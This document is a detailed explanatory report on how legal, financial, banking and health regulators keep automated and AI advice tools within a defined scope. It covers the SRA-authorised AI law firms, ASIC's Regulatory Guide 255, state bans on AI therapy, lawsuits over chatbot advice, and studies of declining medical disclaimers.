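Two states have allowed new kinds of legal provider, in quite different ways. Utah's Supreme Court opened a legal "sandbox" in 2020, separate from the state's later one for AI, and has since extended the trial to seven years. Businesses that are owned by nonlawyers, or that deliver legal help through software or nonlawyers, can apply to offer particular services. The court's innovation office assesses the risk and authorizes only those services, so a company authorized to help with debt cases can't add divorces without further approval.

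The office looks for harm to customers who get a poor legal result, fail to use their rights, or buy a service they do not need. Providers report data on complaints, and have had to tell customers when nonlawyers own the business or when no lawyer provides the service. Customers learn from that disclosure who is behind the service, but not which kinds of case the software handles badly. The limit on services does more to keep a tool within its competence, because it applies even if customers ignore the disclosure.

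Arizona has allowed nonlawyers to own law firms since 2021, under a license for "alternative business structures". A technology company can therefore own an Arizona firm and build its tools, but the license does not allow owners or their software to practice law, and each firm needs a compliance lawyer. Arizona's limits mostly concern ownership and supervision, and the firm's lawyers decide which cases an AI tool should handle.

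### Garfield.Law and other English firms

Garfield.Law is the clearest example of a legal AI with a defined scope. The Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) authorized it in spring 2025 as the first law firm in England and Wales to deliver its services purely through AI. It helps businesses recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000 through the small claims court, according to Legal Futures' *SRA authorises first AI-only law firm*.

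The SRA's announcement describes all but one of the safeguards the regulator checked before authorization. Young described the other, a lawyer's review of drafted documents, to Thomas (2026) in *Future of law*.

| Limit or safeguard | What it should prevent | Who applies it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Only small debt claims | Complex or high-value disputes | The firm and its software, at intake |
| The system cannot propose case law | Invented precedents | The software's design |
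| Every step needs the client's approval | Action the client did not want | The client |
| A lawyer checks documents drafted with a language model | Errors of law or drafting | The firm's lawyer |
| Named solicitors answer for all outputs, and the firm carries insurance | Losses with nobody responsible | The solicitors and the insurer |

The ban on proposing case law is the most instructive restriction. The SRA could have let Garfield cite cases and told its solicitors to verify each one, but that approach produced the entries in Charlotin's database. The ban avoids the problem without relying on anyone's diligence. It probably does little to limit Garfield's usefulness, because a typical debt claim depends on a contract, some invoices and whether the customer paid, but it would severely limit a tool for appeals.

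The client's approval is a weaker safeguard than the lawyer's check. A plumber can confirm that a customer owes £3,200 and that the address is right, but is unlikely to notice a missing legal argument. Young says that lawyers rarely need to adjust Garfield's work and that the human in the loop may soon be "more a risk factor than a benefit", though he has a commercial interest in this being true. Corrections could be rare because the drafts are excellent or because reviewers have stopped looking closely.

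A case that starts under the £10,000 limit can also fall outside the scope later. Suppose the plumber's customer replies that the work flooded the kitchen and claims £12,000 in return. The plumber's claim is still for £3,200, but the dispute is now about the quality of the work, and the larger sum could take it out of the small claims process. Somebody has to notice the change and pass the case to a lawyer, because a filter on the original amount would miss it.

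It isn't clear how far these limits are formal conditions of the license, because the SRA describes them as things it checked or sought assurance about. Legal Futures reported that Garfield was considering expanding into housing disrepair next. It is also unclear from the announcement whether that would need new approval, as a similar expansion of a US medical device generally would.

The SRA authorized a second technology-only firm, LawFairy, in February 2026 to cover immigration, including eligibility for visas and citizenship. Thomas describes its services as delivered entirely through AI, but Legal Futures' *Non-AI technology-only law firm authorised by SRA* explains that the system follows legal rules written as decision pathways and does not generate text by prediction. The system should therefore give the same answer to the same facts every time, and an auditor can trace how it reached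 that answer.

LawFairy told Thomas that its system handles questions with objective criteria and flags others for human input, such as whether an applicant is credible or whether removal would interfere disproportionately with family life. Users can also bring in a regulated adviser at any stage. Sönke Lund, a lawyer who chairs an International Bar Association working group on AI, identified a weakness in cases that fall under an exception nobody encoded. The system would treat such a case as routine and give the wrong answer as consistently as it gives right ones. Lund also doubted that complaints procedures are ready for disputes in which no individual lawyer exercised judgment.

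Thomas reported that, as of April 2026, no other jurisdiction had followed the SRA in authorizing such firms. An officer of the association's technology committee told Thomas that the SRA permits AI-led services only in "narrow, standardised areas of law". The SRA said it had authorized LawFairy in the same way as any other firm, so the firms' business plans may limit their services as much as any rule does.

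Conclusive Legal launched on November 24, 2026 with SRA approval and offers fixed-price litigation and document reviews. Legal Futures' *AI-native litigation firm goes live after SRA approval* (2026) describes it as AI-powered but "human first". Litigation covers much more than small debts, so a fixed list of permitted claims would be harder to write for this firm, and more depends on its lawyers recognizing which cases the AI should not handle. Because the price is fixed, the firm bears the cost of every extra hour its lawyers spend checking.

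## How do financial regulators keep automated advice within its scope?

Financial advice has to suit the person who receives it. In the United States, a registered investment adviser must reasonably determine that its advice fits the client's finances and goals. In Australia, a business that gives personal advice to a retail client must act in that client's best interests. Both duties also apply to robo-advisers, services that use algorithms to recommend or manage investments with little or no human involvement.

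The requirement that advice suit the client limits how many people a simple tool can properly advise. Morgan Lewis' *Investment Adviser Perspectives* (2017) reproduces guidance from staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US investment advisers. The staff had seen robo-advisers that chose a portfolio using only the client's age, income and financial goals. If a tool asks one question about each, with four possible answers, it can sort clients into at most 64 groups, and everyone in a group gets the same portfolio. One group could include both a 45-year-old who owns a house and has a year's salary in the bank and another with the same income and goals who is behind on a credit card.

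To treat these two people differently, the firm has to ask about debts and savings. It can then write separate advice for people in debt or turn them away. Turning them away costs much less, because the software only has to detect the problem, not solve it.

### Australia's Regulatory Guide 255

The Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), which licenses financial advice businesses, has written detailed guidance on keeping automated advice within its scope. The guidance is Regulatory Guide 255, *Providing digital financial product advice to retail clients* (2016). ASIC has made only minor updates to it since, and still listed it in August 2026.

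The guide covers both the law and ASIC's opinion of how to comply with it. ASIC uses "must" for a legal obligation, and "should" or "expect" for what it thinks a firm would generally do to meet one. A firm may comply in another way, but it is then more likely to face questions. The steps on filtering are "should" and "expect" statements.

A firm's duties depend on what kind of help its tool gives.

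| What the tool gives | ASIC's example | License needed? | Best interests duty? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Factual information | A website that lists the features of financial products, without ratings or opinions | No | No |
| General advice | An app that recommends four model portfolios and asks nothing about the client | Yes, unless an exemption applies | No |
| Personal advice | A tool that asks about finances and goals, then recommends one of a few portfolios | Yes, unless an exemption applies | Yes |

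As the second row shows, an app that asks nothing avoids the best interests duty, so firms have an awkward incentive to reduce their obligations by learning less about their clients. The law partly prevents this by also treating advice as personal if a reasonable person might expect the provider to have considered the client's circumstances.

Personal advice can be limited in scope, and ASIC points out that all of it is, to some extent. A human adviser usually explains the limits in conversation. Since a tool has no human adviser to do this, ASIC set minimum expectations for it, including four that deal directly with scope. The firm should:

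1. explain at the outset what advice it is and is not offering
2. make clients actively demonstrate that the advice they want falls within that scope
3. inform clients, at key points, of the limits and what could follow from them
4. filter out clients whom the advice does not suit, or who want advice on something else

For the second step, a firm may ask clients to acknowledge the scope or to answer questions about what they need. The answers are better evidence, since people can tick a box without reading the text beside it. ASIC accepts either method but encourages firms to test whether the one they choose works.

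In the third step, ASIC chose the word "inform" because it does not think that "wordy disclaimers or fine print are sufficient." ASIC describes pop-up messages that remind the client of the tool's limits during the process. These messages are still disclosure, but the client sees them when making the decision they concern.

For the fourth step, ASIC gives the example of an investment tool that ignores mortgages. ASIC expects the tool to show a prompt such as "We have not considered whether you have a mortgage", then ask whether the client would like advice on repaying it. A client who answers yes should leave the tool.

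The prompt identifies clients who want mortgage advice but misses those who need it without realizing it. Someone who would do better to repay the loan, but finds investing more interesting, will answer no and continue. ASIC also expects firms to remove clients for whom the advice is inappropriate, whatever they ask for, so a firm that relied only on such prompts would meet only part of ASIC's expectations.

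When a client gives contradictory answers, ASIC lists three options for the firm: point out the inconsistency and let the client change an answer, contact the client to clear it up, or filter the client out.

ASIC also says it is more likely to scrutinize a tool that advises everybody. This is a sensible warning sign, because a narrow product is unlikely to suit everyone who finds the website. But the number of people a tool turns away is poor evidence that its filter works. Suppose 200 of every 1,000 applicants are unsuitable. A filter that catches 80% of them and wrongly rejects 5% of the suitable applicants turns away 200 people, and 5% of those who get advice are unsuitable. A filter that rejected 200 people at random would turn away just as many, but 20% of those who got advice would be unsuitable. A regulator could distinguish the two filters by submitting invented applicants whose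 correct result it already knew.

The rest of the guide makes a licensed business answerable for the algorithm. At least one of the business's responsible managers must meet the training and competence standards for human advisers. A business that buys the software from another company is still responsible for the advice. ASIC expects it to understand the algorithm's rationale, risks and rules, though not necessarily the code.

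ASIC expects firms to document the algorithm's purpose and scope, test it before launch and regularly afterward, and have a qualified person review a sample of the advice. If an error is likely to cause losses or break the law, the firm should stop giving advice until it has fixed the problem. It should also find the clients affected and compensate those who lost money. One flawed rule can harm many people, so ASIC also tells firms to check whether their insurance would treat all the resulting claims as a single claim.

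### One applicant under two rules

A hypothetical tool recommends retirement portfolios. An applicant aged 45 has $10,000 to invest and owes $8,000 on a credit card at 20% interest. She says she wants the highest possible growth, but a few questions later she says she would sell everything if her investments fell by 10%.

The debt is the larger problem. If she keeps owing $8,000, the card costs her $1,600 a year. Investing the $8,000 at a 6% return would earn her $480 a year, leaving her $1,120 a year worse off than if she paid off the card. The saving from repayment is also certain, unlike the 6% return.

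Her answers about risk could also lead to a harmful recommendation. Suppose the tool scores each answer from 1 to 10 and takes the average. If she scores 9 for growth and 1 for her reaction to losses, she gets a 5, the same as someone who scored 5 on both. The tool recommends half stocks and half bonds. If stocks then fall by 20% and bonds don't move, her portfolio loses 10%, and by her own account she would sell everything at a low price.

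| Stage | Disclosure-only rule | Filtering rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Start | A notice explains that the tool does not consider debts, and she ticks a box | She sees the same notice, and the tool asks what she owes and at what interest rate |
| Credit card debt | No effect | It exceeds the firm's limit, so the tool stops |
| Answers about risk | The tool averages them | If she had no debt, the tool would query the contradiction, pass her to a person or turn her away |
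| Result | A balanced portfolio and a debt at 20% | No portfolio, and a referral if the firm offers one |

Every statement in the disclosure-only version is accurate, and she may have understood it. But she could reasonably have taken "does not consider your debts" to mean that her debts were a separate matter, when her decision to invest at all should have depended on them.

ASIC's example of good practice is fairly close to this case. A client with $7,500 in savings uses a tool that advises only on funds traded on a stock exchange. The tool explains that it doesn't advise on whether to use the money to repay debt, gives some general information about the benefits of doing so, and asks for consent. It then asks about the client's circumstances and would filter out anyone for whom the funds were inappropriate, but ASIC doesn't specify which answers should rule a client out. A firm could copy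 the notice and the consent box but leave the question about debt out of the questionnaire. Its tool would look much like ASIC's example, but it would only disclose that it doesn't advise on repaying debt, without filtering out anyone because of their debts.

The debt rule is hard to write because a tool that turned away everyone with a debt would reject people with mortgages or low-interest student loans, many of whom can sensibly invest. The interest rate matters more than the amount, and other facts can change whether investing makes sense. If the applicant's employer added 50 cents to every dollar she saved for retirement, she might do better to put at least some of the money into retirement savings before paying down her debt.

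If she learns that the tool cannot advise people with expensive card debt, she can also defeat the filter by going back and entering zero. ASIC has noticed that clients "play around" with the inputs, although it raises this in discussing when a firm must issue its formal statement of advice. A firm could flag applicants who change an answer just after the tool rejects them. Flagging clients who change contradictory answers is more delicate, because ASIC explicitly allows firms to let clients correct them, and a client who misread a question should be able to do so.

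In another of ASIC's examples, the tool finds that a client's affairs are too complicated and alerts a human adviser at the same firm, who can see the client's answers, check them with the client and continue from there. This is a good outcome, but it requires the firm to employ advisers. ASIC supports automated advice partly because it is cheap and only around 20% of Australian adults seek personal advice. Someone with $10,000 and a card debt may well not pay for a human adviser. The tool could still show her that her card costs $1,600 a year. Providing this factual information requires no license, and it may be more useful to her than any portfolio.

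### The SEC staff's 2017 guidance

The SEC staff's guidance of February 2017 covered many of the same problems but put more weight on disclosure. It suggested that robo-advisers describe the algorithm's assumptions and limitations, explain how much human oversight each account receives, and warn clients if the advice is based only on the questionnaire. Like ASIC, the staff doubted that people read dense text, so they suggested presenting the most important points before the client signs up, perhaps in pop-up boxes.

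The difference is clearest for a tool that ignores debts. On scope, the staff were concerned that such a tool might mislead clients by implying that it provided a comprehensive financial plan. Clearly disclosing the omission would address this concern, but ASIC would also expect the firm to find out whether the omission made the advice wrong for the particular client.

Besides making disclosures, an adviser still has to give only suitable advice, and the staff suggest considering whether the questionnaire collects enough information to support it. They also suggest that the software alert clients to contradictory answers or flag them for someone at the firm to follow up. The guidance has no separate filtering step, but an adviser that took the suitability duty seriously would have to turn some people away. The guidance is also worded more softly than ASIC's, and most of its suggestions are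 things that a robo-adviser "may wish to consider".

Many robo-advisers also let clients choose a portfolio other than the recommended one. The staff suggested that firms explain why another portfolio might fit better, or use a pop-up to point out a mismatch with the client's stated goal. This respects the client's right to choose, but even after a careful questionnaire leads to a cautious recommendation, the client can switch to a risky portfolio in one click, with only a warning as protection.

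### What regulators found in real tools

The SEC later examined robo-advisers and published its findings in November 2021. Nearly all the firms it examined received a deficiency letter, according to Dechert's *SEC Division of Examinations Issues Risk Alert Regarding Electronic Investment Advice* (2021). Many had not tested whether their platform's advice matched clients' objectives. Some questionnaires used only a few data points, an issue SEC staff had raised more than four years earlier. More than half of the firms had language in their agreements or other documents that could improperly limit their liability to clients.

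A deficiency letter records a compliance problem but doesn't show that a client lost money. The letters also covered many subjects, including advertising, fees and cybersecurity, so "nearly all" is not the share of firms with a bad questionnaire. The findings do show that a general duty to give suitable advice, even with guidance on how to meet it, did not get all these firms to ask adequate questions.

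The SEC staff found no deficiencies in portfolio management at firms with effective compliance programs. This is encouraging, but it is weak evidence that the programs prevent deficiencies, because the same examiners judged the programs and the portfolios, and a well-run firm is likely to do well on both.

Dechert, a law firm that advises the investment industry, objected that regulators were treating the strengths of automated advice as faults. A robo-adviser applies the same rules to every client, which the SEC tends to regard as a failure to treat clients as individuals. The objection has some merit, because consistent rules are easier to test than the judgment of 500 human advisers and aren't affected by fatigue. But consistency only helps if the tool asks about the facts that matter, since a tool that never asks about credit card debt will make the same mistake for every client who has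 it.

Dechert also thought it was not yet feasible for compliance staff, investment managers and software developers to coordinate as closely as the SEC staff seemed to expect. This objection is less persuasive, because the SEC had seen firms whose teams tested their algorithms together at least every quarter, and it is fair to ask a company that sells advice written by software to have its investment experts check the software.

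In 2019, the Australian licensee Lime FS shut down two digital advice tools after the regulator ASIC raised concerns, according to ASIC's *Lime FS Pty Ltd agrees to shut down digital advice tools* (2019). One of the tools covered budgeting, life insurance, tax, investment and superannuation (Australia's retirement savings system). After reviewing a sample of advice files, ASIC was concerned that the tools made inadequate enquiries about clients' objectives, finances and needs, and that Lime FS could not properly monitor the advice, according to ifa's *AFSL forced to shut down robo-advice tool* (2019). Some recommendations conflicted with clients' goals, according to FinanceFeeds' *ASIC concerns lead to closure of digital advice tools*.

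Advice that conflicts with the client's stated goal is a basic failure, because the tool already had the information to avoid the conflict. A fairly simple automatic check might have caught some of these cases before the advice went out, but they weren't found until a regulator read the files. The case also supports ASIC's expectation that a qualified person review a sample of the advice, since a firm that did this properly would probably have found the conflicts before the regulator did.

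Both reviews mainly covered firms' files and procedures. They are good evidence that some tools collected too little information from clients, but they don't show how many unsuitable clients a well-designed filter catches or how many suitable ones it rejects.

### Bank models and their limits

Banks use statistical models for decisions such as whom to lend to, and the customer usually never sees the model or any description of it. Regulators therefore want the bank itself to know the model's limits. The main US guidance dated from 2011 until April 17, 2026, when three federal agencies replaced it with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). (The other two were the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, or OCC, which supervises national banks, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation.)

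Under the new guidance, a bank generally begins developing a model by clearly stating its purpose. The bank normally validates the model before first using it, which includes identifying the model's limitations and clarifying its appropriate uses. If the bank urgently needs to use the model earlier, sound practice is to tell the people concerned about the limitations and to consider restricting the model's use or monitoring its performance more closely.

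The agencies point out that even a sound, accurate model can carry high risk if someone misapplies it. For example, a bank may have a model that accurately predicts which customers will fail to repay car loans. If a manager uses it for loans to small businesses, it may be badly wrong, because a business can fail for reasons unrelated to the owner's record of car payments. The agencies recommend that the bank consider further analysis of the new use and check whether its existing controls are adequate. This is rather like off-label use in medicine, except that a doctor can decide for one patient, while the bank has to consider the whole category of loans in advance.

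The guidance also calls for "effective challenge", meaning critical review by experts who are independent enough to be objective and have enough standing to get the model changed. These experts can act on the limitations they find in the documentation, as could the hospital committees that might have used the federal model cards, whereas a customer who learned about the same limitations could do very little.

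The guidance has much less legal force than this description may suggest. It sets no enforceable standards, and the agencies will not criticize a bank merely for failing to follow it. They can still act if poor management of a model leads to a violation of law or to unsafe or unsound practices. They also expect the guidance to be relevant mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. (In the European Union, the AI Act will impose binding duties on credit scoring from December 2027.)

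The guidance also excludes generative AI and agentic AI, meaning systems that take actions as well as produce answers. The agencies explain in a footnote that they exclude these because they are "novel and rapidly evolving", and leave each bank to choose suitable controls. The guidance therefore covers a bank's conventional model for scoring mortgage applications but not the chatbot that explains mortgages to its customers. It also excludes rule-based software with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it, so it probably doesn't cover a simple fixed rule, such as one that turns away applicants with expensive card debt.

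The agencies planned a joint request for information on generative and agentic AI, according to CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026). In the meantime, other supervisors have written questions for their examiners. State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, and in September their umbrella group published questions, document lists and risk tiers for examining banks' use of AI, according to Pape's *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (2026).

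The OCC followed on November 4 with a framework for its own examiners. It refers to AI as "super intelligence", following a recent executive order, but the term covers ordinary AI and even simple agents that follow fixed rules. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) summarizes the part on scope. Before deploying a system, and after any material change, a bank may document:

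- what the system is and is not designed to do
- who or what may use it
- which data and other systems it may access
- which actions it could take
- when a person may have to review its work or suspend it

This is close to a complete intended-use statement, and unlike most of those for medical devices, it includes the system's permissions. Permissions matter more for an agent than for a tool that only answers questions. For example, a simple agent authorized to start transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with internal drafts (OCC, 2026). A bank can also enforce permissions in software, so an agent without access to the payment system can't make a payment even if it misinterprets its instructions.

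The word "may" matters here too, because the framework sets no requirements or expectations for banks. A bank with no such document has not broken a rule, but the framework will probably still influence banks because they now know what an examiner is likely to ask.

### Advice from language models

Financial regulators have begun warning about chatbots but have so far relied mostly on existing rules. In October 2026, Britain's Financial Conduct Authority urged AI providers to clarify the limits of the financial guidance their chatbots give (EconoTimes, *UK Regulator Urges AI Providers to Clarify Financial Advice Limits*, 2026). It was adding six recommendations from a review of AI in retail finance to its existing work, and planned to test how firms use AI. ASIC had issued a warning about financial guidance from AI earlier in the year. About four months later, a study found that unlicensed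 websites were feeding insurance advice into AI search results (Libatique, *Unlicensed sites fed insurance advice into AI search results, study finds*, 2026). Filters at licensed firms do not protect people who get their advice this way.

ASIC assumed in Regulatory Guide 255, published in 2016, that an automated tool could not explain its limits in conversation, because no human adviser was directly involved. A licensed firm's language model can have that conversation. It could ask the applicant with the card debt what interest rate she pays, detect that her two answers about risk conflict, and explain in plain terms why she should deal with the debt first. A fixed questionnaire can do this only if its designers anticipated her situation.

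A language model is harder than a decision tree to check in the way ASIC expects. A firm can print out a decision tree, test every branch and keep each version for the seven years ASIC asks for, but it can't test every conversation a language model might have. If the firm rents the model, the supplier may change it. A client who wants to invest may also be able to get the model to drop its objection.

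A firm could get much of the benefit of both by having the model ask the questions and ordinary software decide who may continue. The model would record the client's debt and its interest rate, the client would confirm the figures, and the software would apply the firm's limit as a fixed rule. The firm could then test the limit exactly, but it would still have to check that the model asked every client about debt and recorded the right numbers.

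## What rules apply to a general chatbot asked for professional advice?

A robo-adviser gives one kind of advice, and a licensed firm is responsible for it. General chatbots such as ChatGPT will discuss a rash, an eviction notice and a pension in one conversation, usually without anyone licensed being responsible for the answers. Medical device law depends on a product's intended use, so it is hard to apply to a product whose maker offers it for nearly everything.

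Many people ask general chatbots for professional advice. OpenAI said in January 2026 that more than 230 million people a week asked ChatGPT about health and wellness. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) cites older surveys in which one in six American adults consulted a chatbot about health at least once a month. In law, *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work* (Kalish, 2026) reports two studies that found writing flagged as AI-generated in over 18% of court filings by people without a lawyer. That share has risen every year since ChatGPT's release. AI-detection software makes mistakes, and some of these people may have used a chatbot only to tidy their English, so the share who took legal advice from one could be quite different.

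### Why intended use is a poor fit

The FDA judges a product's intended use mainly by the maker's statements, so a developer can probably stay outside device law by saying its chatbot is not for diagnosis, even if it knows people use it for that. If the developer advertised the same chatbot as a way to identify rashes, it would probably be selling a medical device. The exemption for decision support software would not apply, because it covers only software that advises health professionals.

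These rules discourage developers from disclosing their chatbots' limits. A developer that tested its chatbot on skin conditions and published a list of the ones it gets wrong would help patients, but it would also give the FDA evidence of a medical purpose. Legal software companies face the same problem under unauthorized-practice rules.

The rules for lawyers and financial advisers depend more on what a service does, so a disclaimer protects the developer less. In Australia, for example, a chatbot that recommended an investment just after asking about someone's debts would probably be giving personal advice, whatever the developer called it.

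Developers also set limits. OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 prohibited using its services for tailored advice that requires a license, such as legal or medical advice, unless a licensed professional was appropriately involved. Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, organizations that used its models to give consumers legal, medical or financial advice had to disclose the use of AI and have a qualified professional review the advice. Both policies restrict the customer more than the software. A user who pastes blood test results into ChatGPT and asks what to do may be breaking OpenAI's policy, but will normally get an answer.

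In 2025, OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company wants its models to behave, said that models should give people information on legal, medical and financial matters without giving regulated advice. That distinction is hard to maintain once a user has described a particular situation. The same problem arises with ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched in January 2026. OpenAI said that the product was not intended for diagnosis or treatment, but it also invited users to connect their medical records, which makes an answer about the individual patient much more likely.

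### Claiming a license

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 489* (2025), which the governor signed in October 2025, regulates what a health chatbot calls itself. California already restricted the words and letters that imply a health care license. The bill makes those restrictions enforceable against anyone who develops or deploys an AI system that uses the terms in its advertising or "functionality". It also bans wording that implies a licensed human is providing the advice. Licensing boards enforce the law and can seek an injunction, and each use of a prohibited term is a separate violation.

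The word "functionality" presumably includes the chatbot's own replies, which a rule about advertising alone would not cover. But the law applies only to the health professions, and a chatbot that describes itself as an AI does not violate it by recommending a dangerous dose.

Pennsylvania is seeking a similar result under an older law. On May 1, 2026, it sued Character Technologies, whose Character.AI service lets users talk to customizable characters. The Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026) relies on the state's Medical Practice Act, which lets a court stop unlicensed practice without proof that it injured anyone.

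*As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI* (White, 2026) describes how a reporter for the news organization Spotlight PA then tested other role-playing and companion services. Characters on five of them gave a false Pennsylvania medical license number when prompted. The reporter had chosen or described a doctor character each time, so the test is weak evidence of how often ordinary users meet a fake doctor. It does show how easily a regulator can enforce this kind of rule, because anyone can ask for a license number and look it up, while judging the medical advice takes a doctor.

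### Bans on AI therapy

Several states go further for mental health and restrict AI therapy itself as well as the use of professional titles. *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) listed seven such states in November. The details of the five newer laws come mostly from *5 states restrict AI therapy chatbots in 2026* (Becker's Behavioral Health, 2026), which notes that the bans largely rely on states' power to license mental health professionals.

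| State | What the law prohibits | Status in early December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nevada | AI products that claim to provide mental health treatment | In force, with fines of up to $15,000 |
| Illinois | Providing, advertising or offering therapy through AI without a licensed professional | In force, with fines of up to $10,000 |
| Vermont | AI that independently delivers mental health services | In force since June 17 |
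| Tennessee | AI that advertises or presents itself as a qualified mental health professional | In force since July 1 |
| Maine | AI therapy without a licensed professional | In force since July 29 |
| Colorado | AI therapy chatbots, and certain uses of AI by licensed therapists | In force since August 12 |
| Rhode Island | Offering or advertising therapy that no licensed professional conducts | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |

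The count of seven is slightly high, because Tennessee's law, like AB 489, is about titles, and Rhode Island's does not apply yet. Vermont's law has an exception for studies approved by a review board, according to Digital Health Insights (2026). The exception is sensible, because a total ban would make it impossible to find out whether supervised AI therapy works.

It is hard to tell how these laws apply to a general chatbot. Someone who tells ChatGPT about panic attacks every night may get something very like therapy, although OpenAI does not sell it as therapy. Under the Illinois law, as quoted by DLA Piper (2025), a company may not "provide, advertise, or otherwise offer" therapy. Whether a company advertises or offers therapy depends on its marketing, but a court would have to decide whether nightly conversations about panic attacks count as providing it.

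Even a specialized app's apparent purpose can change when its maker changes a few words. Newsday reported that the company behind the chatbot Earkick at first avoided calling it a therapist, then adopted the word after users put it in their reviews, so that the app would appear in searches. The company later backed away from therapy and medical terms. The chatbot may well have given much the same replies throughout.

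Utah's HB 452 allows mental health chatbots to operate if they tell users that they are software and protect what users confide, according to Quartz (2026). Users cannot learn from this disclosure which problems the chatbot handles badly.

California nearly joined the states with bans. SB 903 would have prohibited companion chatbots from providing therapy and barred AI from making therapeutic decisions or interacting with clients independently, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *California AI therapy bot ban heads to governor's desk*. It passed its final votes 40–0 in the Senate and 74–1 in the Assembly, but LegiScan's *CA SB903* (2026) records that Governor Newsom vetoed it on September 30. According to Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026), he thought the restrictions were too broad, partly because a professional would have had to approve routine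 screening results directly, and he invited further work.

More laws of this kind are likely. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts nearly 126 chatbot bills in 37 states this year and tracks restrictions on professional services as a category.

### Lawsuits over unlicensed advice

Several plaintiffs want courts to apply licensing laws to OpenAI. In *Nippon Life v. OpenAI*, pending in federal court in Illinois as of October 9, 2026, the plaintiff is an insurer, not a ChatGPT user. The insurer says that Graciela Dela Torre settled a disability claim in January 2024 and that, when she asked about reopening it a year later, her lawyer told her the release she had signed made this impossible. The case concerns whether AI-assisted legal briefs amount to the unauthorized practice of law and whether OpenAI is liable for them.

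Illinois has a statute from the mid-1800s that bars unlicensed persons from practicing law, and another from 1917 that bars corporations from providing legal services. Kalish considers the 1917 act the obvious fit, but the insurer suing OpenAI did not plead it. If OpenAI won because the court decided that the older act covers only individuals, another plaintiff could still sue under the 1917 act.

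The health cases are in California. In July, a Florida pastor sued over advice that he says led him to delay care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, according to Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*. CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis* describes a suit over advice on mental health treatment. In October, the parents of a woman with epilepsy sued after her death. They allege that ChatGPT effectively practiced medicine without a license by designing a schedule for tapering off her anti-seizure medication, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*.

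The courts have had little time to test these allegations. But the epilepsy case shows why a rule about titles is not enough. If the parents are right about the schedule, it would have been just as dangerous coming from a chatbot that never claimed to be a doctor.

A small Canadian case suggests that a company like OpenAI, which can point to its disclaimers, can't always rely on having published the right information somewhere. Blanchard and colleagues describe *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), in which a passenger relied on what the airline's chatbot told him about discounted fares for bereaved travelers. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate entity. The tribunal rejected this and held the airline responsible, even though the correct information was elsewhere on its website.

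The Air Canada decision is a better guide for companies that deploy chatbots than for those that develop them. The chatbot was answering questions about Air Canada's policy on the airline's own website, so a customer had good reason to treat its answer as the airline's. A clinic would be in a similar position if its chatbot told patients the wrong thing about preparing for surgery. A developer such as OpenAI does not speak for any clinic, and a warning next to its chatbot's answer is easier to defend than the correct text Air Canada had on another page. The decision also came from a small-claims tribunal in one Canadian province, so it doesn't bind courts elsewhere.

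### Do chatbots still say that they are not doctors?

A chatbot could state its limits in the answer itself, where the user will at least see them. *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou, 2025) measured how often models did this. The researchers collected 500 questions that people commonly search for online, from emergencies to drug interactions, and submitted each one to every model three times in early 2025. An answer counted as having a disclaimer only if it explicitly said that the model was not a medical professional or was not qualified to give medical advice, so a suggestion to consult a doctor did not count.

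Models from 2022 included a disclaimer in 26.3% of answers, compared with 12.4% for models from 2023, 7.5% for 2024 and 0.97% for 2025. The 2022 figure comes from one model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, and the averages depend heavily on which models are in the sample. Among the 2024 models, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash gave a disclaimer in 57.2% of answers and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2.5%. Still, none of the four models from 2025 exceeded 2.1%. Across all years, disclaimers were rarest in answers about medication safety and drug interactions (2.5%), where a mistake can be especially dangerous.

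For questions about medical images, the study also reports that the share of answers with a disclaimer fell from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025. The 2025 figure looks wrong, because the study's own results for the four 2025 models average about 10%. The average is that high because Gemini 2.0 Flash still gave a disclaimer in 68.8% of its answers about chest X-rays and about a quarter of its answers about other images.

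Nobody outside the companies knows why disclaimers declined. In *AI companies have stopped warning you that their chatbots aren't doctors*, O'Donnell quotes Pat Pataranutaporn, an MIT researcher, who suggests that dropping them may win users' trust and increase use. That is plausible, but Sharma and colleagues also found that models that read images better tended to give fewer disclaimers, so developers may simply have thought that better models needed them less.

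In *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels*, Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues submitted 227 real patients' messages to four models in July 2025 and rated each answer on a five-point scale, from no disclaimer to an urgent referral. DeepSeek-V3 gave an explicit or urgent referral to a medical professional in 74% of its answers, and the other three models did so in 88–89%. Fewer than 1% of all answers had neither a disclaimer nor a referral.

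| | Sharma and colleagues | Reis and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Questions | Common online searches | Messages from people with undiagnosed symptoms |
| "I am not a doctor" | Counts as a disclaimer | Second-lowest category |
| "You should see your doctor" | Does not count | Second-highest category |
| Result for Grok 3 | Disclaimers in 0% of answers | Explicit or urgent referrals in 89% |

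Both studies tested xAI's Grok 3, so a difference between models cannot explain its two results. An answer that told the user to see a doctor, without mentioning that Grok was an AI, would score zero in the first study and near the top in the second. The questions probably matter too, because whether two drugs interact is a factual question, while someone describing an unexplained lump is practically asking whether to see a doctor. Reis and colleagues kept only messages from people who had not already consulted someone in person about the problem, so a referral was an especially natural reply.

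Both results can be right, because the models' answers had mostly dropped "I am not a doctor" but still included "see a doctor". The advice to see a doctor is more useful because it tells people what to do. It is also closer to deferral, although the chatbot usually gives its own answer first.

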